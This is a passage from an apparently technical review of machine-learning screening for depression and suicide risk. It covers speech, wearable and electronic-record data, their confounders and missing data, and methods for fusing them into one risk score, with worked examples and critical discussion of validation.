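The figures in the first column are too optimistic, since the best of several models on a small dataset may have scored well partly by chance. Those in the second are probably too pessimistic because they include methods that nobody would choose to use. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain, and nearly half the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. On average, 46% of the participants were depressed, so the pooled precision of up to 0.81 is a poor guide to precision in a clinic where 8% of patients are depressed.

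Norbury and colleagues had by far the largest sample of the studies here, with 30,135 speakers recruited online. Each person read a fable aloud and described their mood over the past two weeks, taking about a minute for each task. In a final group not used to develop the model, the AUC for depression was 0.84, and the predicted risks were close to the observed rates. Using only the sound or only the words gave an AUC of 0.78. People counted as depressed if they had both a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more and a reported mental-health diagnosis, and the comparison group had neither. This excluded people who met only one criterion, although the AUC was similar (0.83 to 0.85) under definitions based only on symptoms.

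Norbury and colleagues' figures imply that their speech model had a sensitivity of about 0.60 and a specificity of about 0.87 at the cut-off they used. At a prevalence of 8%, 29% of the people it flagged would be depressed. This is close to the 33% for the PHQ-9, but the PHQ-9 would find 85% of the depressed people instead of 60%. The comparison favours the speech model, because they checked it partly against a questionnaire and not against an interview.

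Results from one research setting often don't carry over to another. Menne and colleagues had earlier reported an AUC of 0.93 at a clinic in Aachen. When they trained models on the 96 Aachen participants and tested them on 39 people at a clinic in Oldenburg, the speech model's AUC was only 0.63. It flagged 95% of the depressed patients but correctly classified only 32% of the healthy people. A model using only age, sex and years of education reached 0.67, and a depression questionnaire reached 0.82. The test group was small, so the exact order of these figures is uncertain. Norbury and colleagues developed their model on 21,379 people, so it should carry over better than one trained on 96, but they tested it only on people recruited in the same way. Of the 68 studies in the review by Uy and colleagues, two tested a model on independent data.

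### What else changes a voice

**Microphone and room.** The Aachen clinic recorded speech on an iPad and the Oldenburg clinic on a Samsung tablet, and neither kept the microphone at a fixed distance from the speaker's mouth. When telling a negative story, depressed patients had more shimmer than healthy people in Aachen (14.7% against 12.7%) but less in Oldenburg (14.7% against 16.9%). Healthy people in Oldenburg therefore appeared to have rougher voices than depressed patients in Aachen. Menne and colleagues attribute this to the recording conditions. The first MFCC, which they consider one of the more robust markers, also differed in opposite directions at the two clinics. Norbury and colleagues found little difference between laptops (AUC 0.83) and phones or tablets (0.86), perhaps because their training data included thousands of different devices.

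**Sex and age.** Men usually have lower voices than women, and in many datasets women are more often depressed. Maran and colleagues report that about 38% of the women and 22% of the men in DAIC-WOZ are depressed, so a model can do better than guessing by recognising the speaker's sex. Developers can check for this by calculating the AUC within each sex. Norbury and colleagues got 0.84 for women and 0.83 for men, which suggests that their model wasn't relying on this shortcut for depression. For anxiety, however, it detected a larger share of the true cases among women than among men. Voices also change with age, and the Oldenburg participants were on average more than ten years older than those in Aachen.

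**Language and accent.** Speaking rate and loudness have shown similar links with depression in several languages. *The order in speech disorder* (2025), a review of speech disorders more generally, suggests that pause measures could also work across languages. Features that depend on particular vowels or words are less likely to work across languages. Norbury and colleagues found similar results for British and other accents, but all their participants lived in Britain or the United States and spoke English as a first language.

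**Medication and illness.** Some antidepressants dry the mouth, which changes the sound of speech, so a model may detect the treatment instead of the illness. Menne and colleagues found no differences between medicated and unmedicated patients, but only about a quarter of the 20 Oldenburg patients took antidepressants, too few to rule out an effect. A cold swells the vocal folds and blocks the nose, which can make a voice rougher and duller, changes that researchers also expect from depression. Tiredness also slows speech. Recording the person again a week or two later is an easy way to check whether a cold was the cause.

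Reading a set text, describing a picture and talking about one's life produce different speech. In one study that Uy and colleagues describe, picture descriptions predicted loneliness, but free storytelling by the same people did not. The length of the answer also affects the measurements. In the German study, patients' negative stories lasted 81 seconds on average and healthy people's lasted 31. The patients' total pause time was therefore much longer (47 seconds against 17), but pauses took up almost the same share of the recording (58% against 56%). The patients also had a lower ratio of different words to total words, which the researchers suggest may be a sign of rumination. But that ratio falls whenever someone talks for longer, because words like "and" are repeated, and the patients may have talked for longer because people in psychiatric care are more used to telling their story.

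Comparing a person with their own earlier recordings avoids some of these problems, since their sex and accent stay the same. In another study in the review, models fitted to individual patients tracked their depression better than general models, which performed close to chance on new people. This approach is useful for monitoring, but people being screened usually have no earlier recordings for comparison.

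### Hesitations that the transcript leaves out

Most speech recognisers leave out "um", repeated words and false starts, because readers prefer clean text and developers often train the software to produce it. *InterView-C* (2026) compared several systems on recorded survey interviews. Most caught no more than 30% of the "um"s and "uh"s, while CrisperWhisper 2, which was built for word-for-word transcription, caught 64–78%. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), a study of 13 speakers, an earlier version of CrisperWhisper caught 93% of the "um"s and "uh"s but got only 30–56% of repeated or broken-off words right.

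Recognisers can also add words. In the survey interviews, Whisper large-v3, a widely used recogniser, inserted about 25 invented passages per hour when it processed whole recordings. Its word error rate was 44.5%, compared with 8.0% when other software had first cut the recordings into stretches of speech. Whisper uses its earlier text to help predict what comes next, so it can keep repeating a phrase through a silence. People who pause a lot may therefore get the least reliable transcripts, yet they are the people for whom accurate measurement matters most in depression screening. The systems also missed 13–23% of one-word answers, which is a problem if a withdrawn patient mostly says "no".

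Losing hesitations can remove a real signal. In the intake data that Lyberatos and colleagues used, people with high ADHD scores averaged 136 filler words and the others 116. A recogniser that kept 30% of these words would leave about 41 and 35, a difference that is much easier to lose among ordinary variation. But people speaking a second language also hesitate often, because they need more time to plan their sentences, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out. A model that treats "um" as a symptom could flag them too often. A cleaned transcript would prevent that, and losing the "erm"s also helped one of Loweimi and colleagues' language models.

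Some recognisers let the user choose what to keep in the transcript, and *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) describes a way to train one model to produce either kind of transcript. Kordt, Pekarek Rosin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hear Hesitation*, trained a small Whisper model to mark hesitations and found that this made it somewhat less accurate. On Malaysian English, the versions that learned the markers got about 12% of words wrong, while the best version, which never learned them, got 9.6% wrong. All the versions were poor at marking pauses, so it is better to measure pauses from the audio. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) takes a similar approach, calculating the length of each pause from the recogniser's word timings and writing it into the transcript in brackets.

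The speech recogniser has to stay the same after developers fit the risk model. If an update starts transcribing "um"s that the old version left out, every patient's filler count will rise, and their risk scores may change even though their health has not.

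## Measuring behaviour and reading patient records

Only one of the four contributions to the invented patient's score came from her recording. The other three, her irregular bedtimes, steady step count and old antidepressant prescription, came from data that already existed. Using this data takes none of her time, but she didn't produce it to describe her mood, so each item has many possible causes besides depression.

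### Turning phone and watch data into features

A phone can log its location every few minutes and the time of every screen unlock, and a watch estimates movement and heart rate all day. Software summarises these data by day or week.

| Data | Typical features | Usual change in depression | Other causes of the same change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Time at home, distance travelled, number of places visited | More time at home, fewer places | Working from home, a sprained ankle |
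| Screen use | Number and length of unlocks, by time of day | More use at night | A new baby, night shifts |
| Calls, messages, nearby Bluetooth devices | Number and length of calls, message counts, other people's devices in range | Less contact | Switching to an app that the call log leaves out |
| Steps | Daily total, minutes of brisk activity | Fewer steps | Winter, injury |
| Sleep | Duration, spread of bedtimes, time awake in bed | Shorter or more irregular | Shift work, alcohol |
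| Heart rate | Resting rate, rate per step | Often a higher resting rate | Poor fitness, fever |

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, followed students at a US university for ten weeks every spring from 2018 to 2021, collecting 705 person-years of phone and Fitbit data from 497 people. Shorter sleep and more phone unlocks at night had the strongest links with depression scores, but the researchers' cutoff for singling out these features was a correlation of only 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

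Location data needs the most processing. Software groups nearby readings into places and usually takes "home" to be wherever the phone is overnight. It can then calculate location entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i. Someone who divides their time equally between home and work has an entropy of 0.69, someone who spends 90% of it at home and 10% at one other place has 0.33, and someone who never goes out has 0. Depression could lower the figure, but so could a new job that allows working from home.

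Developers also have to choose how much time each feature covers. GLOBEM has values for whole days, for four six-hour parts of the day, and for the past one and two weeks. Fulda, Waxse and colleagues (2026), in *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights*, measured how reliability changes with longer periods in 29,303 people from All of Us, a US research programme that links health records with Fitbit data. One day's step count had a reliability of 0.68, meaning that about two-thirds of the variation reflected lasting differences between people. Reliability reached 0.90 at 60 days, with most of the gain in the first 30. A month of data therefore describes a person's habits much better than a day does, but takes longer to show a recent change.

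### Comparing people with others or with their own past

A patient's step count can be low compared with other people's or with her own earlier counts. *Characterizing Physical Activity Trajectories Preceding Incident Major Depressive Disorder Diagnosis* (2026) measured both differences in All of Us data. It compared 829 people in the year before their first recorded diagnosis of major depression with 3,275 people without one, matched on age, sex, body mass index and calendar month.

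Twelve months before diagnosis, the future patients already averaged 792 fewer steps a day than the others (7,568 against 8,360). Their average then fell. The drop was detectable from about four months before diagnosis and reached 428 steps in the month of diagnosis. By then the gap between the groups had grown to 1,109 steps, most of which was already there a year earlier.

A fall of 428 steps is about 6%. Patten, Preble and colleagues (2026), in *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset*, found that daily steps vary with the seasons by about 10% either side of a participant's usual level. The diagnosis study could cancel out this effect by matching by month, but a system monitoring one patient in November would have to estimate how much of her decline is due to the season. The 428 is also an average, so some people's steps may have fallen a lot while others' did not change.

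Developers rescale each feature to compare people with their own past. GLOBEM subtracts the person's median and divides by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles. If a woman's median is 6,000 steps a day and those percentiles are 3,000 and 11,000, a day with 4,000 steps becomes −0.25. This removes stable differences between people due to age, job and fitness, but it also removes those due to long-term depression. Someone who has been depressed for as long as she has owned her watch will look normal compared with her own past, and screening is partly meant to find people like her.

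The patient's night shifts also show why a short record can mislead. If all four weeks of her data come from after the shifts began in March, her bedtimes look irregular compared with other patients' but ordinary compared with her own. With a year of data, the software could identify the month when her bedtimes changed, and the doctor could ask what happened then. Watches have an advantage over speech because earlier data often already exists. For example, All of Us participants could donate Fitbit data from before they joined.

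Combining long-term habits with recent changes may work better than using either alone. *Wearable-Derived Long-Term Behavioral Patterns and Short-Term Dynamics Associated With Depressive Symptom Severity* combined the two for 248 Fitbit users and reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for demographic information alone. The Fitbit data therefore added fairly little, and the sample was small.

Methods that compare people with their own baseline are best suited to monitoring. HealthDay's *Smartwatches may soon predict a depression relapse* (2026) describes a study of 93 Canadian adults who had recovered from depression, in which wearable data showed signs of relapse weeks or months ahead. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge whether someone's symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened since a questionnaire at least 50 days earlier. Separate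 prompts covered sleep, activity, location and phone use, and another combined the findings. Without any training on other people's data, the system did as well as or better than the best conventional models. However, it needs an initial questionnaire score, which is itself informative because someone who began at zero can't improve.

### Missing days

Watches run out of battery, phones lose data, and people withdraw permission. In GLOBEM, about 14.5% of location data was missing. *Remote Assessment of Disease and Relapse in Major Depressive Disorder (RADAR-MDD)* followed 623 people with a history of depression in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands. Almost 80% stayed for the maximum time available, but only 110 had more than half of their data across all data types.

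A gap in wearable data can be a symptom, since someone who stops getting up may also stop charging their watch. RADAR-MDD found no link between the severity of depression at the start and the amount of data, but this doesn't rule out gaps when depression worsens later. Gaps also reflect people's circumstances. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* found that All of Us participants wore their Fitbits on fewer days if they were younger, female, Hispanic, on lower incomes, less educated or uninsured. A model that uses the number of missing days as a feature may therefore detect poverty instead of withdrawal.

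The alternatives also have drawbacks. Filling gaps with the person's median, as the GLOBEM researchers did where an algorithm required complete data, makes an unrecorded week in bed look like a normal week. Excluding people with too many gaps removes those who stopped wearing the device. The All of Us diagnosis study included only days with at least 10 hours of wear and people with at least six usable months, so its step counts may understate how far activity falls in those who become most ill.

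### Tests on new groups of people

Models often perform well within a single study. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 studies of 1,189 patients and found a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.93, better than the PHQ-9. But these figures came from internal validation, which tests a model on data from the same study, and the review sought studies that compared people with diagnosed depression and healthy people. *Student Mental Health Screening via Fitbit Data Collected During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) reported an F1 of up to 0.78 for depression, but all its participants came from one institution.

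The GLOBEM researchers tested 18 algorithms both within a dataset and across datasets. The algorithms predicted whether a person scored above 2 on the PHQ-4, a four-question form on depression and anxiety, or had a similar result on a longer questionnaire. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the best algorithm in each setting. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing would score 0.50.

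| Training and test data | Xu and colleagues' association-rule model | Reorder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's earlier weeks, then their later weeks | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Three years' students, then the remaining year's | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Before the pandemic, then after it began, and the reverse | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| The same people in different years | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The 0.69 probably comes partly from recognising individuals. In another test, a simple model that had seen 50 days of data from each of 705 participants could identify the right person for 46% of the remaining data. A model that recognises someone can reuse their earlier depression label, but this doesn't help with new people. The pandemic also halved students' daily steps, so a threshold that suited 2019 would have been wrong in 2020.

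*PULSE* (2026) describes a study in which models of mood transferred poorly between countries but worked much better after researchers adapted them to each country and person. *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study* combined 282 people from clinical and non-clinical groups. Its model had an AUC of 0.82, but the recruitment site was a strong predictor. A clinic that screens all its patients at one site could not use that predictor.

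The newest methods have made modest progress. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, trained a small language model to describe two weeks of behaviour in words and then predict the questionnaire score from that description alone. On GLOBEM students from a year not in its training data, its average error for depression was 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.26 for the best earlier method, 1.34 for ordinary linear regression and 1.68 for GPT-5.0 prompted without any training on the task. An error of 1.22 is still large, given that clinicians usually treat a score of 2 or 3 as the cut-off.

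### Face, head and gaze

Video requires a camera pointed at the patient, so it suits recorded interviews better than daily life. OpenFace, a common free program, estimates head position, gaze direction and the strength of facial "action units" in every frame. Each unit is a movement such as raising the corners of the mouth. Depression tends to reduce smiling, head movement and the range of gaze. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) summarises each signal with 18 statistics, such as its average and number of peaks, to obtain 882 features shared by two datasets.

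One dataset came from a German trial of 256 people, half of whom had depression according to a structured clinical interview. The other was E-DAIC, a set of 275 recorded interviews in English labelled by PHQ-8 score. Models trained on all the German participants and tested on 56 E-DAIC interviews reached AUCs of 0.55 to 0.70, depending on which part of the German session they used. The best model used a phase in which participants only watched the screen. A model trained on E-DAIC itself reached only 0.58, so the transfer result is encouraging, but 0.70 is probably an overestimate because it is the best of seven versions tested on 56 people.

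In the other direction, one model had an AUC of 1.00 on a test set of at most 13 people. Its macro-F1 was only 0.33 because it ranked people correctly but put them all on the same side of the cut-off. The only test in this direction with a larger group gave an AUC of 0.57. Models that predicted the severity of depression did worse still when moved from the German data to E-DAIC, with an agreement of at most 0.21 (where 1 is perfect).

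These figures are far below the F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.90 given for systems combining sound, video and text in a review by Hussain, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), *Depression detection using deep learning and large language models from multimodalities*. The review attributes differences in accuracy mainly to the datasets, participants and test procedures.

### What a patient record measures

Developers usually build features from the diagnoses, prescriptions, visits and social circumstances coded in a record. A diagnosis can become a yes-or-no feature or the time since the code first appeared. Visits become counts, such as the number of emergency visits in the past year. Clinicians rarely enter the codes for social circumstances, which cover problems such as homelessness.

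All of these features depend on contact with services. A diagnosis code appears only if someone falls ill, seeks help and sees a clinician who recognises and records the illness. Someone with depression who never sees a doctor has the same empty record as someone in good health. Fulda and colleagues required two codes on different dates before counting a disease, which removes some coding errors but also people who came only once. They warn that links between activity and later disease may partly reflect coding practices, delayed diagnosis or treatment. In the diagnosis study, a "new" case of depression meant one with no earlier code, and half of the patients had less than 9.5 years of earlier records.

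Contact with services also differs between groups. Patten and colleagues found that 43% of the All of Us participants who received a free Fitbit had inadequate access to healthcare, against 33% of those who already owned one. The owners also walked more, with a median of 6,867 steps a day against 5,797. If developers train a model on people who bought their own devices, they will be using data from people with healthier habits and fuller records than many of the patients the model later screens.

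The patient's prescription is ambiguous because doctors also prescribe some antidepressants for other conditions, such as amitriptyline for nerve pain. She came in about her back, so the 0.08 that the prescription added to her score might reflect an old pain problem. A better feature would include the drug, the dose and the reason for the prescription, but the reason is often recorded only in the notes.

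### Features from free-text notes

Clinical notes contain much that diagnosis codes leave out. Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health in electronic health records*, trained language models to find problems with housing, work, transport and social support in the notes of cancer patients. The models identified 94% of the patients with such a problem, while diagnosis codes identified 2%. However, the best models had a macro-F1 of only about 0.7 on individual mentions.

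Suppose a note reads: "Denies suicidal thoughts. Mother had depression. Low mood after divorce in 2011, resolved." A language model looking for risk factors has to recognise that the patient reported no suicidal thoughts, that the depression was the mother's and that the low mood has passed. It can miss a problem that the clinician described indirectly, or infer one that nobody mentioned. Clinicians also copy old text into new notes, so a crisis from years ago can seem to recur every month. Guevara and colleagues found that adding a patient's race or gender to otherwise identical text sometimes changed the models' answers, and that this happened more often with ChatGPT than with models trained for the task.

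Small error rates add up over a long record. If a language model wrongly finds past self-harm in 1% of notes, and the errors are independent, a patient with five notes has a 5% chance of at least one false entry, and a patient with 100 notes has a 63% chance. People with chronic illnesses would collect the most false risk factors because they see doctors more often.

An extracted feature also looks the same as a coded fact in the risk model. SHAP could correctly attribute a higher score to past self-harm even if the patient had never harmed herself. Developers can reduce this danger by storing the sentence each feature came from so that the doctor can check it, and by having clinicians read a sample of notes without seeing the software's answers. Much of the published research offers little guidance on clinical notes, because most of the studies Chen and colleagues reviewed used social media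 posts, in which people write about themselves.

### Predicting suicide from records

The most advanced use of patient records is in predicting suicide, because health services hold records on millions of people and can link them to later deaths. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits Using Electronic Health Records* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) used data on almost three million patients in seven US health systems. After visits to mental-health specialists, the 5% with the highest risk scores accounted for 43% of the suicide attempts and 48% of the suicide deaths in the next 90 days. Of the patients in this group, 5.4% attempted suicide and 0.26% died by it. The model identified a group at much higher risk, but flagging only that group would have missed more than half of the attempts and deaths.

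The US Veterans Health Administration has used a suicide-risk model in routine care since 2017. Its programme, REACH VET, scores patients' records every month and lists the 0.1% at highest risk at each facility. Clinicians review these patients' care and contact them. A group this small would account for only 4% of suicides even if its suicide rate were 40 times the average. At that rate, if the average were about 40 per 100,000 a year, roughly one in 750 of the people listed would die by suicide in the following month.

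*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment Suicide Risk Modeling Clinical Program* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared veterans on the programme's high-risk list with veterans just below the threshold for listing and with similar veterans from before the programme. Over six months, the programme was associated with more outpatient appointments, more new safety plans, fewer mental-health admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts, but there was no detectable change in deaths. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes in veterans' care may explain part of the difference, but it is the best evidence that acting on such a list can improve care.

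Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, tested Vanderbilt University Medical Center's model on 77,973 new patients, running it in the background before showing anyone the scores. In the highest-risk group, clinicians would have had to screen 23 people to find one with suicidal thoughts recorded in the next 30 days, and 271 to find one who attempted suicide.

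Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) then tested two kinds of alert at three neurology clinics, in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*. The model flagged 596 visits, about 8%. Doctors decided to screen in 42% of cases when a pop-up interrupted them, and in 4% when the warning appeared only in the patient's chart. A score that doctors don't have to look at changes very little, although frequent pop-ups could lead doctors to dismiss them.

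The broadest evidence is less favourable. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering more than 35 million records. The algorithms missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or came to hospital for self-harm, classifying them as low risk. Of those classified as high risk, 6% died by suicide and fewer than 20% returned to hospital for self-harm. These percentages are much higher than Simon and colleagues', probably because many of the studies covered people who had already harmed themselves or followed patients for longer. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than older risk scales and shouldn't be used to decide who receives treatment.

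Their objection is strongest when a low score leads a service to withhold care. A list like REACH VET's, which adds a phone call and a review for a few people, does less harm when it is wrong, provided that everyone else still receives the usual care. It is much harder to establish whether the extra contact prevents suicide attempts. The Vanderbilt trial had about 300 patients in each group, and none had a recorded attempt in the following 30 days. At the earlier study's rate of one in 271, a trial would need about 13,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a halving of attempts.

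## Combining the streams into one risk score

The woman's risk score of 0.34 came from a single model that took features from her recording, a month of phone and watch data and her medical record all at once. The developers could instead have built one model per stream and combined the results, or used a neural network, a Bayesian network or a language model to combine the streams. The choice affects how much data they need, what happens when a patient has no phone data, and how much a doctor can learn about where the score came from.

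### Lining up the periods

Her recording covers two minutes of one day, her phone data four weeks and her record ten years. *Latent Space Data Fusion Outperforms Early Fusion* (2025), a study of data from phones and similar devices, lists this kind of mismatch as a major hurdle. The simplest remedy is to choose an index date, the day the score refers to, and measure every time window back from it. The model might then use the recording made that day, the 28 days of phone data before it and every diagnosis coded before it, but nothing entered later. If the phone stopped logging three weeks before the index date, it is safer to treat the phone data as missing than to treat old data as current.

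Another remedy is to put the streams on a common time step. In *BRI-MH*, Mann, Anand and Shah (2026) propose a score recalculated every week, and *HARBOR* (2025) uses monthly observations of physical, behavioural and self-reported signals over four years. This keeps the data tidy, but a two-minute recording then has to represent a whole week or month.

Even with matching dates, the streams provide different information. An episode of depression in 2016 reveals little about a patient's mood today, although it makes another episode more likely. A record may therefore work best as a starting risk that current data can revise. In the test by Norbury and colleagues, a positive result from speech multiplied the odds of depression by 4.7. Such a result would raise a risk of 5%, estimated from the patient's record, to about 20%, and a risk of 20% to 54%.

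The problem also arises within a single interview, on a scale of seconds. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti avoided it by averaging each facial measure over the whole session, but this discards information such as whether a patient's face went still when a particular subject came up. Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Depression Detection*, describe a newer system that matches sound and video moment by moment.

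### Early fusion

Early fusion joins the features from all streams into one row per person and trains one model on the rows. The model can therefore learn how features interact, for example that irregular bedtimes matter less in someone whose step count is steady.

The method needs many people with data in every stream. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti had 680 features for each of 180 people: 384 for the words, 148 for the face and 148 for the voice. With more features than people, a model can easily find patterns that exist only by chance. A stream with many features can also outweigh one with few, such as ten from a medical record.

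A missing stream leaves a gap in that person's row of data. Some models built from decision trees, including XGBoost, can learn to handle gaps, but only if the training data had similar ones. Otherwise developers have to fill the gap with an estimate or train a separate model for every combination of streams, which means 15 models for four streams.

Early fusion is fairly easy to explain because SHAP can treat every feature the same way. This is why the first patient's pauses (0.09) and old prescription (0.08) appeared on one scale. Embeddings are still harder to explain, as they are when speech is used alone.

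Papers don't always use the term "late fusion" consistently. In *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders*, Cenacchi, Richards and Cao (2025) describe their method as late fusion, but they join 1,536 numbers from words, sound and face before any model makes a prediction.

### Late fusion and a worked case

Late fusion trains one model per stream and combines their risk scores, often by averaging them. The models can be trained on different people, so a developer could fit the records model to millions of patients and the speech model to a few thousand. Only the combining step needs people with data in every stream. However, the models must predict the same outcome. Averaging the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 90 days with the chance of a high PHQ-9 score today gives a meaningless number.

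Suppose four models assess a second invented patient. Each model's weight, shown in the last column, is proportional to its AUC minus 0.5, which is its margin over guessing.

| Stream | Risk score | AUC of the model | Equal weight | Weight from AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Audio | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Behaviour | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
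| Records | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Combined score | | | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The plain average is (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.35) / 4 = 0.49. The weighted score uses the margins over guessing as weights. These are 0.21, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which add up to 0.51, so the score is (0.21 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.35) / 0.51 = 0.53. With a threshold of 0.50, she would be flagged for assessment under the weighted score but not under the plain average.

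The weights are uncertain too. In a study of 180 people, 56 of them depressed, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.05, as large as the audio model's margin over guessing. If the text model's true AUC were 0.66 and the records model's 0.70, the weighted score would fall to 0.49. A system should probably show any score this close to the threshold as borderline.

When a stream is missing, the software can leave it out and rescale the other weights. Without the text, this patient's score falls to about 0.41 under either rule. Without the audio, her plain average rises from 0.49 to 0.52, so the software would flag her if the microphone failed.

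Late fusion makes each stream's contribution easy to explain. If every model's average score is 0.30, the patient's weighted score is 0.23 above average, and the text accounts for 0.16 of that. Finding which words mattered requires a further attribution inside the text model. Late fusion also can't learn combinations of features from different streams, because each model receives data from only one stream.

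Hamza-Cherif and Settouti also tried giving the text model more influence when its score was far from 0.5 (gating) and training a small model to combine the three scores (stacking). On 275 E-DAIC interviews, the AUC was 0.650 for plain averaging, 0.662 for gating, 0.671 for stacking and 0.686 for weights based on AUC. They treat this comparison as exploratory, and the ranking might differ in another sample.

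### Fusion inside a neural network

A neural network can also combine streams partway through its calculations. Each stream first passes through its own layers, which compress it into a short list of numbers. The network then joins the lists and makes its prediction from them. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the network can learn which parts of each stream to keep. Some of the small networks that Norbury and colleagues used work this way. They compressed 1,024 numbers describing the sound to 25 before adding a few measures of speech timing, which kept the sound from outweighing the timing.

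*Latent Space Data Fusion Outperforms Early Fusion* found that this approach worked better than early fusion on its phone-type data. But the network must learn to represent each stream as well as predict the condition, so it generally needs more data than the simpler methods, and research datasets in mental health often have only a few hundred participants.

Developers can prepare a network for missing streams by hiding some of them at random during training, or by having it reconstruct the missing stream from the others. Dai and colleagues found many such methods in research on recognising emotions, but very little work on depression. The one depression system they describe in detail, Dis2DR, transfers what a network has learned from complete data to one that receives fewer streams. With a single stream, it did 9.8% better than an earlier system on a standard set of German recordings.

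A reconstructed stream is a guess based on the other streams, so it adds no new facts about the patient. If the written explanation mentions reduced activity, the doctor may believe a watch measured it.

Fusion inside a network is also harder to explain. Attribution methods can trace a prediction back to the original inputs, but the layers in between mix the streams, and the values in those layers have no predefined meaning.

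### Bayesian networks

The Bayesian network that Norbury and colleagues built from the speech of 30,135 people has a table of probabilities for each condition, symptom and input. In the model, depression and anxiety influence symptoms such as poor sleep, which in turn influence what small neural networks detect in the recordings. The software takes the neural networks' outputs and works backwards to the probability of each symptom and condition. The tables also reflect how reliable each input is. For poor sleep, the three inputs had AUCs of 0.62, 0.66 and 0.68, and combining them in the Bayesian network gave 0.71.

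Suppose that 30% of the people in the second patient's group are depressed. All four of her scores are above 0.30, so under this method every stream raises her risk, even the records at 0.35. If the four models are well calibrated and make independent errors, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds of 0.43 by 5.4 for text, 1.6 for audio, 2.3 for behaviour and 1.3 for records. This gives odds of 10.6, or a risk of 91%, compared with the plain average of 49%. The true figure is probably in between, because the streams overlap. Someone who talks about feeling low often sounds low as well, so multiplying both results counts some of the evidence twice.

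Such overlap is one reason to check the final probabilities against real outcomes. Norbury and colleagues used data from a further 6,325 people to correct their model's probabilities, after which the predicted and observed rates of depression differed by 1.8 percentage points on average. All six authors founded, work for or have been paid consultants to thymia, the company behind the model, so a test by an outside group would be valuable.

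A Bayesian network needs a label for every symptom as well as for the condition, and someone has to decide which quantities influence which. Norbury and colleagues started from published studies of how symptoms are related. They also required every symptom to have at least one input based on the sound of the voice, so that the network could still estimate symptoms a person avoided mentioning.

The network can still calculate a probability when some streams are missing. On development data, the AUC for depression fell from 0.84 to 0.72 when the network had only the sound and timing of the fable, and to 0.77 when it had only the sound of people describing their mood. The words of those descriptions alone did as well as both sound inputs together, but they had an advantage because the task asked about the past two weeks, the same period as the questionnaire.

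The symptoms make this method the easiest to explain in clinical terms, and the doctor can remove a symptom that has another cause. However, the 2026 version combined only different aspects of speech. Norbury and colleagues suggest adding phone and watch data to measure sleep and restlessness, but they haven't tested this.

### Language models that combine the streams

If software turns every stream into text, a language model can read them together and return a score. The prompt might include a transcript, a list of diagnoses and a line saying that average sleep fell from 7.1 to 5.2 hours. *ProMind-LLM* (2025) combines behavioural data with people's own reports of their mental health in a similar way. Its developers first trained the model on mental-health text and added a step to help it process numbers. It did substantially better than general-purpose language models on two real-world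 datasets, including GLOBEM.

That is a fairly low bar, because GPT-5.0 with no training for the task did worse than ordinary linear regression in the GLOBEM test described earlier. *HARBOR* notes that most earlier studies tested language models on open-ended clinical questions, not on producing calibrated risk scores.

Some newer systems feed sound and video directly into the language model, without first describing them in words. Dai and colleagues separate systems that only attach extra features to the text from those that match the meaning of sounds, images and words inside the model. Text often remains the strongest stream. In one study they review, language models estimating scores on the 24-point PHQ-8 scale from E-DAIC transcripts had a typical error of 3.98 points, compared with 6.51 for a network using sound and video.

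A prompt can simply state that there is no phone data, but no fixed rule determines how the score should then change. Developers can check the effect by deleting one stream at a time from complete cases and comparing the scores. Explanations are also easy to obtain, but there is no separate measure of how much each stream contributed to check them against.

### Testing with streams missing

Dai and colleagues list common reasons for incomplete data in clinics, including poor audio, broken cameras, privacy concerns and patients who don't want to be filmed. Most tests of missing streams don't reproduce these conditions. Norbury and colleagues, for example, withheld inputs from people who had supplied them, but people who refuse to describe their mood may differ from people who agree.

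Cenacchi and colleagues argue that combining streams protects a system when one stream fails, for example when a telephone service has no usable transcripts. Their model using only sound and face classified the severity of depression with an accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.85 for all three streams. But they trained a separate model for each combination, so the 0.83 shows how well a backup model trained without transcripts could do, not how a three-stream model would perform if it suddenly lost its transcript.

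Before using a system, developers should measure its accuracy for each combination of streams that patients are likely to have, and choose a threshold for each combination. The written explanation should also name the streams used to calculate the score, since a doctor may otherwise assume that the system used the patient's medical record when it had none.

### How much the extra streams add

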